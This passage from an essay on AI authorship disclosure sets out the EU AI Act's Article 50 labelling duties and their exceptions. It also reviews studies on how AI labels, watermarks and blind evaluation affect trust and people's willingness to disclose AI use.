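Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned in the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). A July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed other parts of the Act but left this date largely unchanged, according to the law firm Steptoe. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that only providers of generative AI systems already on the market got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to mark those systems' output.

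In the Act, *providers* develop AI systems or put them on the market, and *deployers* use them professionally. These are the duties most relevant to authorship:

| Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | When this is already obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | Some standard editing |
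| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work |
| Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | Human review or editorial control, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |

An artistic deepfake must be disclosed in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work", as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, according to COBALT, another law firm. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

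The exception for edited text gives publishers a lawful way to avoid the disclosure penalty. Pearl Cohen explains that the text must have undergone human review or editorial control, and that a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for it. Greenberg Traurig concluded from the draft guidelines that the oversight had to be substantive rather than a quick human check. This could encourage publishers to check AI text properly, but readers who care who wrote an article will still not find out.

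The duties to tell readers about AI do not cover most of the work in the label experiments. A short story does not normally inform the public on a matter of public interest, and a programmer who sends code to a colleague is not publishing it. A published article about diet could be covered, unless an editor reviewed it and took responsibility for it.

Machine-readable marks could still make concealment riskier for stories and other work outside those duties. In the payoff example, they would raise q. But a mark helps only if it survives and somebody checks it. LeeYouk cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube visibly labeled only 61% of test uploads with standard AI marks and commonly removed the marks.

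Labels can also mislead people about the content that lacks them. In another experiment cited by LeeYouk, labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made participants more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Participants seem to have treated the label as evidence about whether the claim was true, though it only indicated that AI had made the image.

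### Reducing the cost of honesty

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when disclosure was compulsory, so a legal duty to disclose will not by itself remove the loss of trust. Employers, editors and clients can try to reduce it by changing what evaluators learn about AI use and when they learn it.

**Rating work blind**, without telling evaluators who made it, prevents a label from affecting their ratings. It can also improve the work. In Almog's experiment, people used AI more and got more pictures right when the HR specialist would see only their accuracy. This is the best-tested of the remedies, and it works well when an employer wants accurate results and can measure them. But an employer hiring for a job that people must do without AI has good reason to ask how much of an applicant's work was their own. Blind evaluators may also still react to their own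 guesses about who made the work.

**Disclosing AI use after a first score.** An evaluator could record a score, learn how the work was made, and then change the score if there was a good reason. An organisation could use the difference between the two scores to measure how strongly each evaluator responds to AI use.

None of the experiments described here tested this procedure. Evaluators might keep their first score to seem consistent, which would hide their real reaction. Workers would also still know that their AI use would be revealed, so they might avoid AI, as Almog's workers did. The first score would change that incentive only if it decided something by itself, such as who makes the shortlist.

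Disclosures that describe what the person did and checked have had mixed results. Li and colleagues found no detectable penalty for essays labeled as AI-edited, and Keenan and colleagues found none for text labeled as reviewed by researchers. But saying that a doctor was involved in AI medical advice, or that AI had only proofread a text, did not restore trust.

More detailed disclosure does not necessarily increase trust. LeeYouk built a prototype social media feed in which creators could say which parts of an image AI had made, and why. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it with images of a current conflict. Creators found it useful for explaining their decisions, but viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the content more. LeeYouk also cites a study of news in which people said they preferred detailed disclosures, yet trusted and subscribed less when they got them.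 The reason for using AI may matter more than the amount of detail. In another study LeeYouk cites, people responded better to AI-generated news images when the organisation said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money, but they still trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs.

Freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study said they would disclose more under policies that encouraged AI, but a client would still need to test whether they do. Those who had worked under explicit policies before were better at interpreting new ones. A policy also needs examples, because freelancers and clients disagreed about what counts as a minor task. For instance, freelancers saw drafting an email as minor, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer.

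Permission and detailed descriptions rely on people telling the truth about what they did. Someone who would conceal AI use can just as easily claim falsely to have checked every line. Saved drafts and prompts would make such claims easier to verify and give wrongly accused authors evidence for their defence. But they take time to keep and inspect, and one creator LeeYouk interviewed considered prompts private creative work.
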